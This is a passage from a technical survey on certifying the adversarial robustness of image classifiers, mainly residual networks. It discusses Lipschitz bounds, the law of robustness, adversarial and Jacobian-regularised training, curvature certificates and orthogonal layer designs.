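| Steep step | 10 | 100 | 0.000045 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the scores by ten cuts the loss by a factor of almost 7,000 without changing the radius. The steep step has the same loss as 10x but a tenth of the radius, and its decision boundary actually lies only 0.1 from the input at x = 1. Anyone choosing between the first and third functions by loss would pick the less robust one.

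Once a network classifies every training input correctly, larger scores always lower the loss further. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) restates a theorem about homogeneous networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number multiplies its score by a fixed power of that number. If the average loss of such a network on n training examples ever falls below 1/n, the loss then tends to zero while the weights grow without limit. In practice, weight decay or the end of training stops this growth.

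Larger scores alone do not change the certified radii, but they make L alone useless as a measure of robustness, as *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper instead measures the average distance to the decision boundary, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled.

There is a good reply to this explanation: gradient descent does more than lower the loss. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, show that it also favours a large normalised margin, which is the smallest training margin divided by a power of the length of the weight vector θ. For a two-layer ReLU network with hidden weights W and output weights v, the link to the radius is short. L is at most ‖v‖·‖W‖, which is at most ‖θ‖²/2, so

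margin / L ≥ 2 · margin / ‖θ‖².

A larger normalised margin therefore guarantees a larger radius. For a linear classifier without a bias, ‖θ‖ equals L, so gradient descent maximises the smallest true radius. For other networks, the guaranteed radius may be far below the true one, so maximising the guarantee may not give the most robust network.

### Random networks are already sensitive

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, and several theorems show that such networks already have adversarial perturbations much smaller than the input. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, studied fully connected networks with one output, H hidden layers of N neurons each, and Gaussian weights scaled so that each hidden layer preserves the input's length on average. Without bias terms, the ℓ2 Lipschitz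 constant is, with high probability,

L ≈ √(d · ln(eH)),

up to a constant factor, where d is the number of input values. The score is typically about as large as ‖x‖, so the radius is of order ‖x‖/√d, divided by a factor that barely grows with depth. Going from 1 to 50 hidden layers multiplies L by only about 2.2. The product bound behaves very differently. A square weight matrix with this scaling has a spectral norm of about 2.8, and the 49 matrices between 50 hidden layers multiply to about 10²². Much of the product bound's looseness is therefore present before training starts.

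These matching bounds require the layer width N to be at least of order d·H⁶·ln(eH), where d is the input dimension and H is the number of hidden layers. For CIFAR-10 inputs and ten hidden layers, that is about ten billion neurons per layer if the unstated constant is 1. If the network has biases, the lower bound still holds, but the proven upper bound grows with the square root of depth.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove a similar result for convolutional networks with two classes. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the prediction at a given input. If most input values are well away from zero, this length is of order ‖x‖/√d. The distance cannot be much smaller in general, because a random linear classifier already requires a perturbation of that order.

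The proof is easiest to understand if one follows the gradient continuously from the input. With high probability, the score at the input has absolute value at most some constant a, and its gradient there has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays at least 2C/3. Following it for that distance therefore changes the score by at least (2a/C)·(2C/3) = 4a/3, enough to reverse its sign. The gradient at the input is informative in this case because the proof also limits how much the gradient changes nearby.

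Daniely and Mehalel assume a constant number of layers, a limit on how quickly the number of channels can grow from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function. The smoothness assumption excludes ReLU, although they conjecture that similar ideas would work for it. Their architecture also has no skip connections or batch normalisation.

In these theorems, a "small" perturbation is small relative to the whole image. The quantity ‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square pixel value, about 0.5 for a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image. A perturbation of that size is under 2% of the image's norm, but it is larger than all three customary radii for CIFAR-10. The theorems therefore do not rule out certificates at 36/255 for a random network unless their unstated constants are well below 1. The naturally trained ResNet-56 described earlier lost its margin within a radius of only 0.07.

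The theorems also establish little about networks after training. Frei and colleagues object that trained networks are not random, and Dirksen and colleagues leave trained ReLU networks to future work, though they mention an analysis for smooth activations that extends to "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly move. Khromov and Singh's measurements showed that ordinary training can change sensitivity a great deal. Random initialization alone cannot determine how robust a trained network will be, because adversarial training also starts from random weights and produces more robust networks.

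### Gradient descent can converge to a non-robust network

Even when a robust network exists, gradient descent may not find it. Frei and colleagues prove this for data that form k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular, and all points in a cluster share a label.

For example, let d = 10,000 and k = 100, with exactly perpendicular centres, half of the clusters in each class, and every input at its cluster's centre. Any two centres are about 141 apart, so no classifier can keep every input more than about 71 from the decision boundary. Frei and colleagues' robust network achieves this. It has one ReLU neuron per cluster,

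ReLU(4μ·x/d − 2),

where μ is the cluster's centre, and it adds or subtracts the neuron's output according to the label. At each input, only one neuron is active, so the score responds to only one of the 100 directions.

The weight vector of the best linear classifier is the sum of all 100 centres, each multiplied by its label of ±1, divided by d. This classifier also classifies every input correctly, but it responds to all 100 directions at once, so a perturbation that moves slightly along each of them changes the prediction at a distance of √(d/k) = 10.

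| Classifier | True distance to boundary | Radius from global constant | Radius from local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReLU neuron per cluster | 71 | 5 | 50 |
| Best linear classifier | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The global Lipschitz constant gives the robust network the smaller certificate, because all 100 neurons are active together somewhere in the input space. A local constant avoids this problem because no second neuron can become active within a distance of 50.

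Gradient flow converges to networks that, like the linear classifier, are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Frei and colleagues prove that if gradient flow reaches a low enough training loss, a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes the network's predictions at nearly all test inputs. The same direction, up to sign, works for all these inputs and for every two-layer ReLU network, of any width, to which gradient flow could converge. In the proof, each hidden neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training inputs to which all clusters contribute similarly, so the network responds to every cluster's direction.

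This result also answers the argument from the normalised margin. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved an earlier version for nearly perpendicular training points and concluded that a large margin relative to the weights can conflict with a large distance to the boundary. *Feature Averaging* (2024) extends the result from gradient flow to gradient descent, with only the hidden layer trained. The trained network's radius is smaller by a factor of order √k than that of a robust network known to exist.

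The theorem shows no meaningful loss of robustness when the data has only a few clusters, because √(d/k) is then of the same order as √d. The bound also weakens if one label is rare. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu et al., 2021) proves that, for symmetric and linearly separable data, gradient flow with leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs, converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin. But adding three points to any linearly separable dataset can make gradient flow converge to a linear classifier with a smaller margin. Even the largest linear margin may be poor, as the table shows.

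*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) cites a more favourable result, a proof that gradient flow learns robust classifiers for Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres of equal length. Frei and colleagues' theorem also covers perpendicular centres, so the results must differ for another reason, such as the activation function or the number of clusters.

These proofs don't transfer directly to residual networks. A skip connection copies its input whatever the weights are, so multiplying the weights by a constant no longer multiplies the score by a fixed power of that constant. Frei and colleagues cite an extension to a broader family of networks, but their own theorem is for two-layer networks.

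The distances in the theorem are also much larger than those seen on images. With 3,072 input values, its assumptions allow at most about 300 clusters, and the best linear classifier then has a radius of about 3.2. The proofs therefore show how training can reduce robustness by a factor of √k, but they do not explain an adversarial input at a distance of 0.07.

### The law of robustness

A network may also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input values each and a family of functions with p parameters. The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise, meaning that the input does not fully determine the label. Let σ² be the average variance of the label for a given input. If a function in the family has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε, then with high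 probability

L ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where C stands for constants and logarithmic factors. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property, for instance, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.

The argument is simplest for random labels of 1 and −1. A smooth function is nearly constant on such data, so the chance that a given one fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula L ≳ √(nd/p). A network with about n parameters may be able to fit the data, but only with L of order √d. Keeping L constant requires about nd parameters.

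Without label noise, even a small family might contain a smooth function that is always right, so no such lower bound could hold. This makes the law hard to apply to image datasets, where most labels are unambiguous. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the test error of good non-robust models as the noise. They also point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the bound.

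"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that a robust ImageNet model would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the networks trained robustly at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. The paper calls this discussion highly speculative, partly because the estimate depends on a guess at the effective dimension of images.

The law seems much less restrictive at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. Its formula assumes inputs with a typical length of about 1. If we leave out C, take ε/σ as 1, and suppose that pixel values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the bound in pixel units is about 4·√(n/p). With ResNet-110's roughly 1.7 million parameters and 50,000 training images, this gives L ≥ 0.7. A function with scores of 1 and −1 and this Lipschitz constant would have a radius of about 1.4, ten times 36/255. The estimate is rough, and images that form tight clusters would raise the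 bound, but it gives no reason to think that ResNet-110 is too small for certificates at 36/255.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough to construct a robust function by placing a smooth bump of the right sign at each training input, but gradient descent may not find such a function. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites a proof that random-feature models, in which only the last layer is trained, remain non-robust at every size. Frei and colleagues' theorem also holds at every width. Gupta and colleagues found that wider ResNets were more robust, which is consistent with the law but does not follow from it.

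The law concerns the global Lipschitz constant, which is the steepest slope anywhere and may occur far from the data. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the labels while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to a wider range of losses but leaves local Lipschitz constants as an open question. A network could therefore satisfy the law and have small local constants at most inputs, even if its global constant is large.

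Von Berg and colleagues give a version for classifiers that does not depend on the scale of the scores. It assumes that every classifier in the family has at least some minimum error on the full data distribution. When p is at least n and d is large, a classifier whose training error is below this minimum has an average distance to the decision boundary of at most order √(p/(nd)). In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this distance increased with width.

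Other work has removed some of the original assumptions:

- Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured a bound of order √(n/m) for two-layer networks with m neurons and weights of any size. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved it up to a logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations.
- Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped isoperimetry. Their bound for arbitrary bounded data is of order n^(1/d), which for CIFAR-10 is only 1.004 before constants.
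- Peter proved the law for networks with K outputs. The bound on the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is smaller by a factor of √K, unless the noise is independent of the input.

### Does accuracy require a large bound?

A network never needs a large Lipschitz constant L to be accurate, because dividing all its scores by L reduces the constant to 1 without changing any prediction. It is harder to keep the network accurate while limiting how much every layer can amplify a perturbation.

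*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) compares two small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10. Both reached about 45% accuracy. The network trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, and weight decay had a product bound of 7,618.8. The other had a bound of 15.2. It was trained with Muon, an optimiser that limits the spectral norm of each weight update, and a further step after each update reduced any singular values that were too large.

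The bounds use the root-mean-square (RMS) norm, which is the ℓ2 norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, multiplying the bounds by √(10/3,072) converts them to the ℓ2 norm. The table gives the results, assuming the networks took pixel values between 0 and 1 as input.

| Training | Bound, RMS norm | Bound, ℓ2 norm | Margin needed at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
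| AdamW, weight decay | 7,618.8 | 435 | 87 |
| Muon, limited singular values | 15.2 | 0.87 | 0.17 |

A smaller bound could reflect only smaller scores, so the comparison needs separate evidence of robustness. Newhouse and colleagues attacked 2,000 test images, and the constrained network kept more of its accuracy under larger perturbations. Its average probability for the correct class started lower but fell more slowly as the perturbations grew. The researchers do not report certified accuracy.

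The experiment shows that at 45% accuracy, the bound can be 500 times smaller without reducing accuracy. It doesn't show whether this holds at the much higher accuracies that good CIFAR-10 classifiers reach. LipNeXt is better evidence for that, since it reaches 85.0% accuracy with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

The drop in performance was much larger for a transformer with 145 million parameters, which Newhouse and colleagues trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in internet text. They limited the norm of every weight matrix and removed layer normalisation. The bounds in the table use the largest RMS norm over all token positions.

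| Limit on each weight norm | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Training tokens | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 0.7 billion | 14 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 0.7 billion | 292 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 2.8 billion | 160 |
| None (baseline) | none | 39.4% | 0.7 billion | 148,480 |

Matching the baseline required four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The size of this bound partly reflects the calculation's assumption of the worst case at every step, not just the network's sensitivity. The bound for an attention layer depends on the product of the largest possible sizes of its inputs. With weight norms of 16, the calculation allows these sizes to grow by a factor of at least 10²⁰ over the network's 24 residual connections, but the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160.

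The small activations show that on real text the network operates far from the conditions the bound assumes. They do not prove that the slopes are small, since a function can stay within a narrow range and still change steeply. Newhouse and colleagues give no lower bound on the transformer's Lipschitz constant, so it is unknown how many of the 264 orders of magnitude reflect real sensitivity.

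## What adversarial training and Jacobian penalties change

Adversarial training and Jacobian penalties discourage steep slopes in a network, which natural training does not, but they do so only at and around the training images. A global Lipschitz bound must hold for every possible input, so these methods can make a network much harder to attack without making the bound any more useful.

### The min–max objective and the search inside it

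Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(F_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where ℓ is the loss and n the number of training examples. The usual method, described by Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, approximates the inner maximum with the projected gradient attack PGD. For each batch, the optimiser updates the weights as if the images that PGD has perturbed were the training data.

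PGD starts from a random point in the ball around xᵢ and repeats the step

x_k = Π[x_{k−1} + α · s(∇ℓ(x_{k−1}))].

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and α is the step size. The function s divides the gradient by its length for ℓ2 perturbations and keeps only the sign of each entry for ℓ∞ perturbations. Π projects back onto the ball. With ten steps, each weight update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

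PGD can miss the true maximum. If the loss along some direction rises from 0.1 to 0.3, falls, and then has a narrow peak of 5, a search that begins on the first slope may stop at 0.3, and the weight update won't account for the peak. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but proving robustness requires an upper bound.

Even solving the inner problem exactly would establish the worst case only around the training images. A new image may still lie close to the decision boundary, so a certificate has to be computed for each test image.

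### Effects near the data

As long as a perturbation δ doesn't switch any ReLU on or off, the network is linear and the scores change by exactly J(x)δ, where J(x) is the Jacobian. The largest change within the ball is then ε‖J(x)‖. To maximise this change, an attack multiplies its current direction by J and then by Jᵀ, as power iteration does.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) prove a formal version of this in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. If the ball lies inside one linear region and the step size tends to infinity, adversarial training is equivalent to adding a penalty on the Jacobian's norm at each training image, computed by power iteration. The proof requires an attack that maximises the change in the scores rather than the cross-entropy loss. The equivalence gives another reason for the underestimate, since power iteration approaches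 the spectral norm from below.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 tested the theory by comparing four ways of training a seven-layer convolutional network: natural training, adversarial training, a penalty on the Jacobian norm at the training images, and a penalty on the spectral norm of each layer. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty considerably reduced the singular values of the Jacobian up to the last hidden layer, measured at 200 test images and their perturbed versions, but the layer penalty had almost no effect. The same two methods considerably improved accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, and the layer penalty again had almost no effect, both on this network and on a 28-layer wide residual network.

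Roth and colleagues also measured how far an input can move before its pattern of active neurons changes. Adversarial training made the linear regions around test images much larger but had no effect on those around random inputs. A global Lipschitz constant covers random inputs too, so it can stay large even when every slope near the data has decreased.

Adversarial training can also reduce the Jacobian norm near the data only modestly. In *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), adversarial training alone reduced the norm on CIFAR-10 test images by a factor of three at most. Combining it with all the other defences tested, including a penalty on the slope of the loss, reduced the norm by a factor of ten. Dividing the local estimate of 235 for the naturally trained ResNet-110 by three would still leave a required margin of about 16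 at a radius of 36/255.

Smaller slopes only help if the margin doesn't shrink as much. Wang and Liu measured how far a 20-step PGD attack moved the scores of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On average, the scores moved less when the attack succeeded than when it failed. Wang and Liu conclude that training had flattened the network too much around the successfully attacked images and left the decision boundary too close to them. Part of the result may have a simpler explanation, which is that images with large margins can withstand large changes in their scores, so attacks on them can fail even when the scores move a lot.

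### Effects on the global bound

A network can be robust even if its product bound is large. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 1,000 and applies a ReLU, and the next multiplies by −1,000 and applies another ReLU. The output is always zero, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product bound is a million. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves that even the true constant can be arbitrarily large in a network that is perfectly robust at radius ε, provided that images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. The gap between classes leaves room for steep slopes that no perturbed image can reach.

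The paper also compares four architectures on CIFAR-10, including ResNet-18, each trained naturally and with three forms of adversarial training. The layers' ℓ∞ norms were similar or larger after adversarial training, and the increase was especially clear for ResNet-18. This is only indirect evidence that adversarial training does not reduce the product bound, because the norms are those of convolutional and dense layers, and the scaling in batch normalisation can offset any change in a convolution's norm.

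The same problem affects the paper's experiments on shrinking the norms. Without a penalty, a naturally trained ResNet-18 kept 37.0% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of 1/255 per pixel value. The strongest weight decay lowered this to 28.2%, and the strongest penalty on the ℓ∞ norms lowered it to 20.0%, while limiting each layer's singular values to 1.5 raised accuracy to 43.2%. At 4/255, accuracy was nearly zero with every method. If batch normalisation restored the scale that the penalties removed, the networks' real slopes may not have fallen.

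Neither Roth and colleagues nor the 2020 paper reports both local Jacobian norms and a full product bound for the same residual networks. Delattre and colleagues make the closest comparison, using ResNet-110s trained with noise, and found that only the local estimate fell steadily.

### Penalising the Jacobian directly

Jacobian regularisation leaves out the attack and adds the size of the Jacobian to the loss:

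ℓ(F(x), y) + (λ/2) · ‖J(x)‖_F².

With ten classes, the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is at most √10, or about 3.2, times as large as the spectral norm.

In *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, Wu and Li (2024) derive the Jacobian penalty from the min–max objective. To first order, a perturbation of length ε raises the loss by at most ε times the length of the loss gradient. The cross-entropy loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2 with respect to the scores, so the increase is at most √2·ε‖J‖_F. Because 2ab ≤ a² + b², this is at most ε/2 + ε‖J‖_F². For ℓ∞ perturbations, the corresponding penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of J.

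Wu and Li recommend penalising the Jacobian of the scores rather than the gradient of the loss, because the loss gradient is close to zero when the network is confident and correct, even if the scores change steeply.

Computing J exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 for an ImageNet network. A random projection can estimate ‖J‖_F² with only one. Let r be a vector with one entry per class, each chosen at random to be 1 or −1. A backward pass gives Jᵀr, and the average of ‖Jᵀr‖² over all choices of r is ‖J‖_F². For example, if J = [[2, 0], [1, 0]], then r = (1, 1) gives 9 and r = (1, −1) gives 1. Their average is 5, which equals 2² + 1². An individual estimate can be far off, but the errors average out over many training steps.

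The optimiser must then differentiate the estimate with respect to the weights, which requires further passes. Even so, one projection takes less computation than ten PGD steps. Penalising the spectral norm instead requires power iteration at every image, and Roth and colleagues found that this takes as much computation as adversarial training. They expect the Frobenius penalty to protect less well against iterative attacks, because it also penalises directions that the network barely stretches.

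*Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) penalises a different norm, the length of the Jacobian's longest row, which is the steepest slope of any single class score. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, this penalty improved a 16-layer wide residual network's accuracy on unperturbed images and its robustness to attacks.

Adding random noise to the inputs has a similar effect. If each input value receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the squared change in the scores averages about σ²‖J‖_F² for small σ. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) concludes that penalising this change ultimately penalises the Lipschitz constant. That conclusion is too strong to base a certificate on, because the penalty applies only at the training points. Wu and Li's derivation does not give a certificate either, because its first-order approximation ignores any change in the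 slope between x and x + δ.

### A standard and a Jacobian-regularised network compared

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, tested whether a Jacobian penalty reduces proven local bounds as well as measured slopes. Their algorithm is related to LipSDP but is faster and computes local bounds. It uses the ball around the input to narrow the possible slopes of each activation function. It solves a small optimisation problem for each layer in turn instead of a large one for the whole network, so the computation grows in proportion to depth.

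The experiment compares two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, one trained normally and one with a Jacobian penalty. Both reached at least 98% accuracy. The table gives the share of test images misclassified under a PGD attack at each radius, and the average proven bound over 20 images for a ball of the same radius.

| Radius (ℓ2) | Failures, standard | Failures, regularised | Local bound, standard | Local bound, regularised |
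|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9.65% | 4.25% | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| 1/32 | 2.11% | 1.94% | 56.8 | 49.8 |
| 1/128 | 1.99% | 1.88% | 25.9 | 17.2 |
| 1/256 | 1.95% | 1.87% | 17.5 | 7.4 |

The regularised network has lower values at every radius. At the smallest radii, however, most failures are probably images that the networks misclassify without any attack. The difference at 1/256 is only 0.08 percentage points, or eight images in 10,000.

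Xu and Sivaranjani also computed certified radii for the regularised network, choosing the best of eight ball sizes for each image. For one image with a margin of about 1.47, a ball of radius 1/2 gave a certified radius of 0.0174, and a ball of radius 1/32 gave 0.0211. A ball of radius 1/64 had a much smaller Lipschitz bound, but the certified radius could not exceed the ball's own radius, 0.0156.

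The average certified radius was 0.0122, compared with 0.0020 from the product bound of 236.4. Most of this sixfold gain came from calculating the bound more accurately, rather than from local information. In a ball of radius 1/2, the bound was 59.96 for all 20 images, so the position of the ball made no difference. Using that bound alone gives an average radius of 0.0079, which is 3.9 times the radius from the product bound. Smaller balls contributed a further factor of 1.6.

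Even the largest certified radius, 0.021, is less than a sixth of 36/255. Yet the network classified 95.75% of test images correctly under attack at a radius of 0.5. The attack may have missed some adversarial inputs, but much of the gap is probably because the bounds are still loose even with the better algorithm.

The experiment also does not show whether the penalty increased the certified radii, because Xu and Sivaranjani report none for the standard network. At a radius of 1/2, the penalty lowered the bound by 24%, but if it lowered the margins by the same proportion, the certified radii did not change. The networks were small and had no skip connections, and extending the method to residual networks is future work.

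### From a gradient to a proof with curvature

The gradient at an input becomes useful for a proof once there is a limit on how quickly it can change. Let m be the lead of the predicted class over a rival class, g the length of the gradient of this lead at x, and C a curvature bound, meaning that the gradient changes by at most C times the distance moved. At a distance t from x, the slope is at most g + Ct. Adding up the slopes over a distance r shows that the lead is still at least

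m − g·r − C·r²/2.

This stays positive up to the radius

r = (−g + √(g² + 2Cm)) / C.

For m = 1, g = 1 and C = 2, the radius is (−1 + √5)/2, or about 0.62. With several rival classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii computed for each.

At a flat spot, where g = 0, the formula now gives a finite radius of √(2m/C), which is 1 in this example. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies m, g and C by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. If L is a Lipschitz bound for the lead, the curvature certificate is at least as large as m/L whenever C is at most 2L(L − g)/m. In the example, this holds when L is at least 1.62.

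Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derived this closed formula and a way to compute C layer by layer. If a function f follows a function u, the curvature of the combination is at most

C_u · L_f + C_f · L_u².

In the first term, f amplifies the change in the slope of u. In the second, u amplifies the change in the input to f, and the slope of u also multiplies the slope of f, so the Lipschitz constant of u appears twice. The skip connection adds no curvature because it is linear.

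The squared term makes this calculation unsuitable for an ordinary deep residual network. Suppose each of 54 blocks has a Lipschitz bound of 2 and a curvature bound of 1. The rule gives C of about 1.6 × 10³². Even with a gradient of zero and a margin of 10, the certified radius is only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, slightly less than the product bound gives. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) derives a similar bound for plain networks, in which the product of all the layer norms is multiplied by a sum of partial products. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the curvature bounds of the layers add up.

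Curvature certificates also need smooth activation functions, such as ELU or tanh. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so no finite C exists.

Entesari and colleagues reduce the bounds further by fixing one of the two compared points at x, since a certificate only compares x with other points. For tanh, the steepest line from the point at x = 2 to another point on the curve has a slope below 0.582, although the global Lipschitz constant is 1.

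They then added the curvature bound to the training loss, without using adversarial examples. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results from 2024. The Lipschitz penalty is the earlier method by Fazlyab and colleagues, and SLL is a type of 1-Lipschitz residual layer.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Natural | 80.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
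| Convolutional | Lipschitz penalty | 58.6% | 36.3% | 18.4% | 7.4% |
| Convolutional | Curvature penalty | 61.2% | 49.5% | 33.4% | 17.0% |
| Fully connected | Natural | 61.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected | Lipschitz penalty | 60.6% | 42.7% | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| Fully connected | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.1% | 40.8% | 29.2% |
| SLL | No curvature penalty | 57.2% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 26.5% |
| SLL | Curvature penalty | 53.2% | 46.6% | 39.3% | 31.6% |

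The curvature penalty raised certified accuracy in every case, although it lowered the SLL network's ordinary accuracy by four points. Entesari and colleagues also used a modified cross-entropy loss, so the penalty may not account for the whole gain. Later designs, such as LipNeXt, have improved on these results.

A curvature bound can also prove that an attack exists. Moving a distance r against the gradient leaves a lead of at most m − g·r + C·r²/2. If g² is greater than 2Cm, this bound becomes negative just beyond r = (g − √(g² − 2Cm))/C. For m = 0.2, g = 1 and C = 2, no perturbation smaller than 0.17 changes the prediction, but moving just beyond 0.28 against the gradient does.

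On a fully connected network with 56.19% accuracy, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of test images at 36/255. Their attack certificates gave an upper bound of 49.74% on the true robust accuracy, and an actual PGD attack lowered that bound to 48.46%, leaving an uncertainty of 1.3 percentage points.

### Does certification require adversarial training?

Residual networks can satisfy Lipschitz certificates without adversarial training, though it is often claimed to be necessary. Natural training alone usually fails, as the zeros in the table illustrate, but the networks with curvature penalties reached useful certified accuracy without adversarial examples. The small constrained network that Newhouse and colleagues trained also reached a low Lipschitz bound without them. Neither result involves a deep, standard ResNet, but the SLL network shows that residual layers can also be certified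 without adversarial training.

Adversarial training is also not generally sufficient for a useful global certificate, because its objective has no term that limits the product bound. It may, however, help a verifier that examines only the region around an input. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) tested such a verifier on CNN-A-Adv and CNN-A-Adv4, two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. Under ℓ2 perturbations, the verifier certified more than three times as many images as β-CROWN and BICCOS, which split the problem into cases and bound each one. A low certified share for an adversarially trained network may therefore reflect the choice of verifier more than the network. These were small convolutional networks, so the result may not carry over to deep residual ones.

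Training for a small Lipschitz constant makes verification easier, even when the verifier does more than divide a margin by that constant. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines bound propagation with constraints from semidefinite programming. On most of the Lipschitz-regularised MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks tested, its verified accuracy came close to the upper limit set by PGD attacks and was consistently higher than the accuracy certified with the product bound or LipSDP. On networks without such regularisation, the 2026 paper found SDP-CROWN's bounds too loose. Limiting the Lipschitz constant is therefore the more direct route to a certificate when the network can be retrained. An evaluator who cannot retrain an adversarially trained network should try a local verifier before concluding that the network cannot be certified.

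## Building and training residual networks that meet the bound

Anyone who can retrain a network can build the Lipschitz bound into its design. Brau and colleagues split this into two tasks, constructing a network with a known Lipschitz constant and training it to produce large margins despite that constraint. The skip connection complicates the first task because a branch with a constant of 1 can give a block with a constant of 2. Designers have dealt with this by tying the branch's weights, removing its activation function, or giving up the skip connection.

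### Three ways to constrain the weights

A linear layer Wx + b is 1-Lipschitz if no singular value of W exceeds 1. Most designs aim for an orthogonal W (WᵀW = I), whose singular values all equal 1, so the layer preserves every distance. Layers that shrink some directions make the certificate weaker than it could be. For example, if each of 54 layers has norm 1 but shrinks the difference between two classes by 5%, the margin falls to about 6% of what it could have been but is still divided by L = 1 in the certificate.

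Parseval networks, a 2017 design, add the penalty (β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖_F² to the loss. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on the penalty alone changes a singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Four such steps take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. But the classification loss moves the weights away from orthogonality, so W only comes close to being orthogonal. If 54 layers each end up with a norm of 1.02, the product of their norms is 2.9. A penalty therefore does not guarantee any particular value of L, so a certificate requires an upper bound computed from the final weights.

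Parameterisation avoids this problem. The optimiser changes an unconstrained matrix θ, and the network uses W = Φ(θ), where Φ returns a permitted matrix for every θ. One choice is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, θ − θᵀ has the form [[0, −a], [a, 0]], and its exponential is a rotation by the angle a. The guarantee holds before, during and after training, apart from numerical error, but every training step has to compute Φ and differentiate through it.

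After training, a dense layer can store W and run as fast as an ordinary one. This is harder to achieve for convolutions. The Cayley, LOT and BRONet designs apply Φ separately at each frequency of the Fourier transform, so every layer needs a transform and its inverse even at test time. SOC approximates the exponential of a convolution with a truncated series and must evaluate it for every input. AOL only rescales the weights, which guarantees a norm of at most 1 but not orthogonality.

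The remaining option is to start with an orthogonal W and take only steps that keep it orthogonal. The optimiser removes the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices, then updates W to W·exp(Δ), where Δ is a small matrix with Δᵀ = −Δ. Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, the updated W is too. This gives the same guarantee as parameterisation without placing Φ inside the network. Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution kernels, so a network trained this way has to combine neighbouring pixels by other means.

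### The convex potential block

Constraining W is not enough for a residual block, because the branch's output may point in the same direction as its input. The convex potential layer (CPL) from 2022 prevents this by using the same matrix on both sides of the activation:

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

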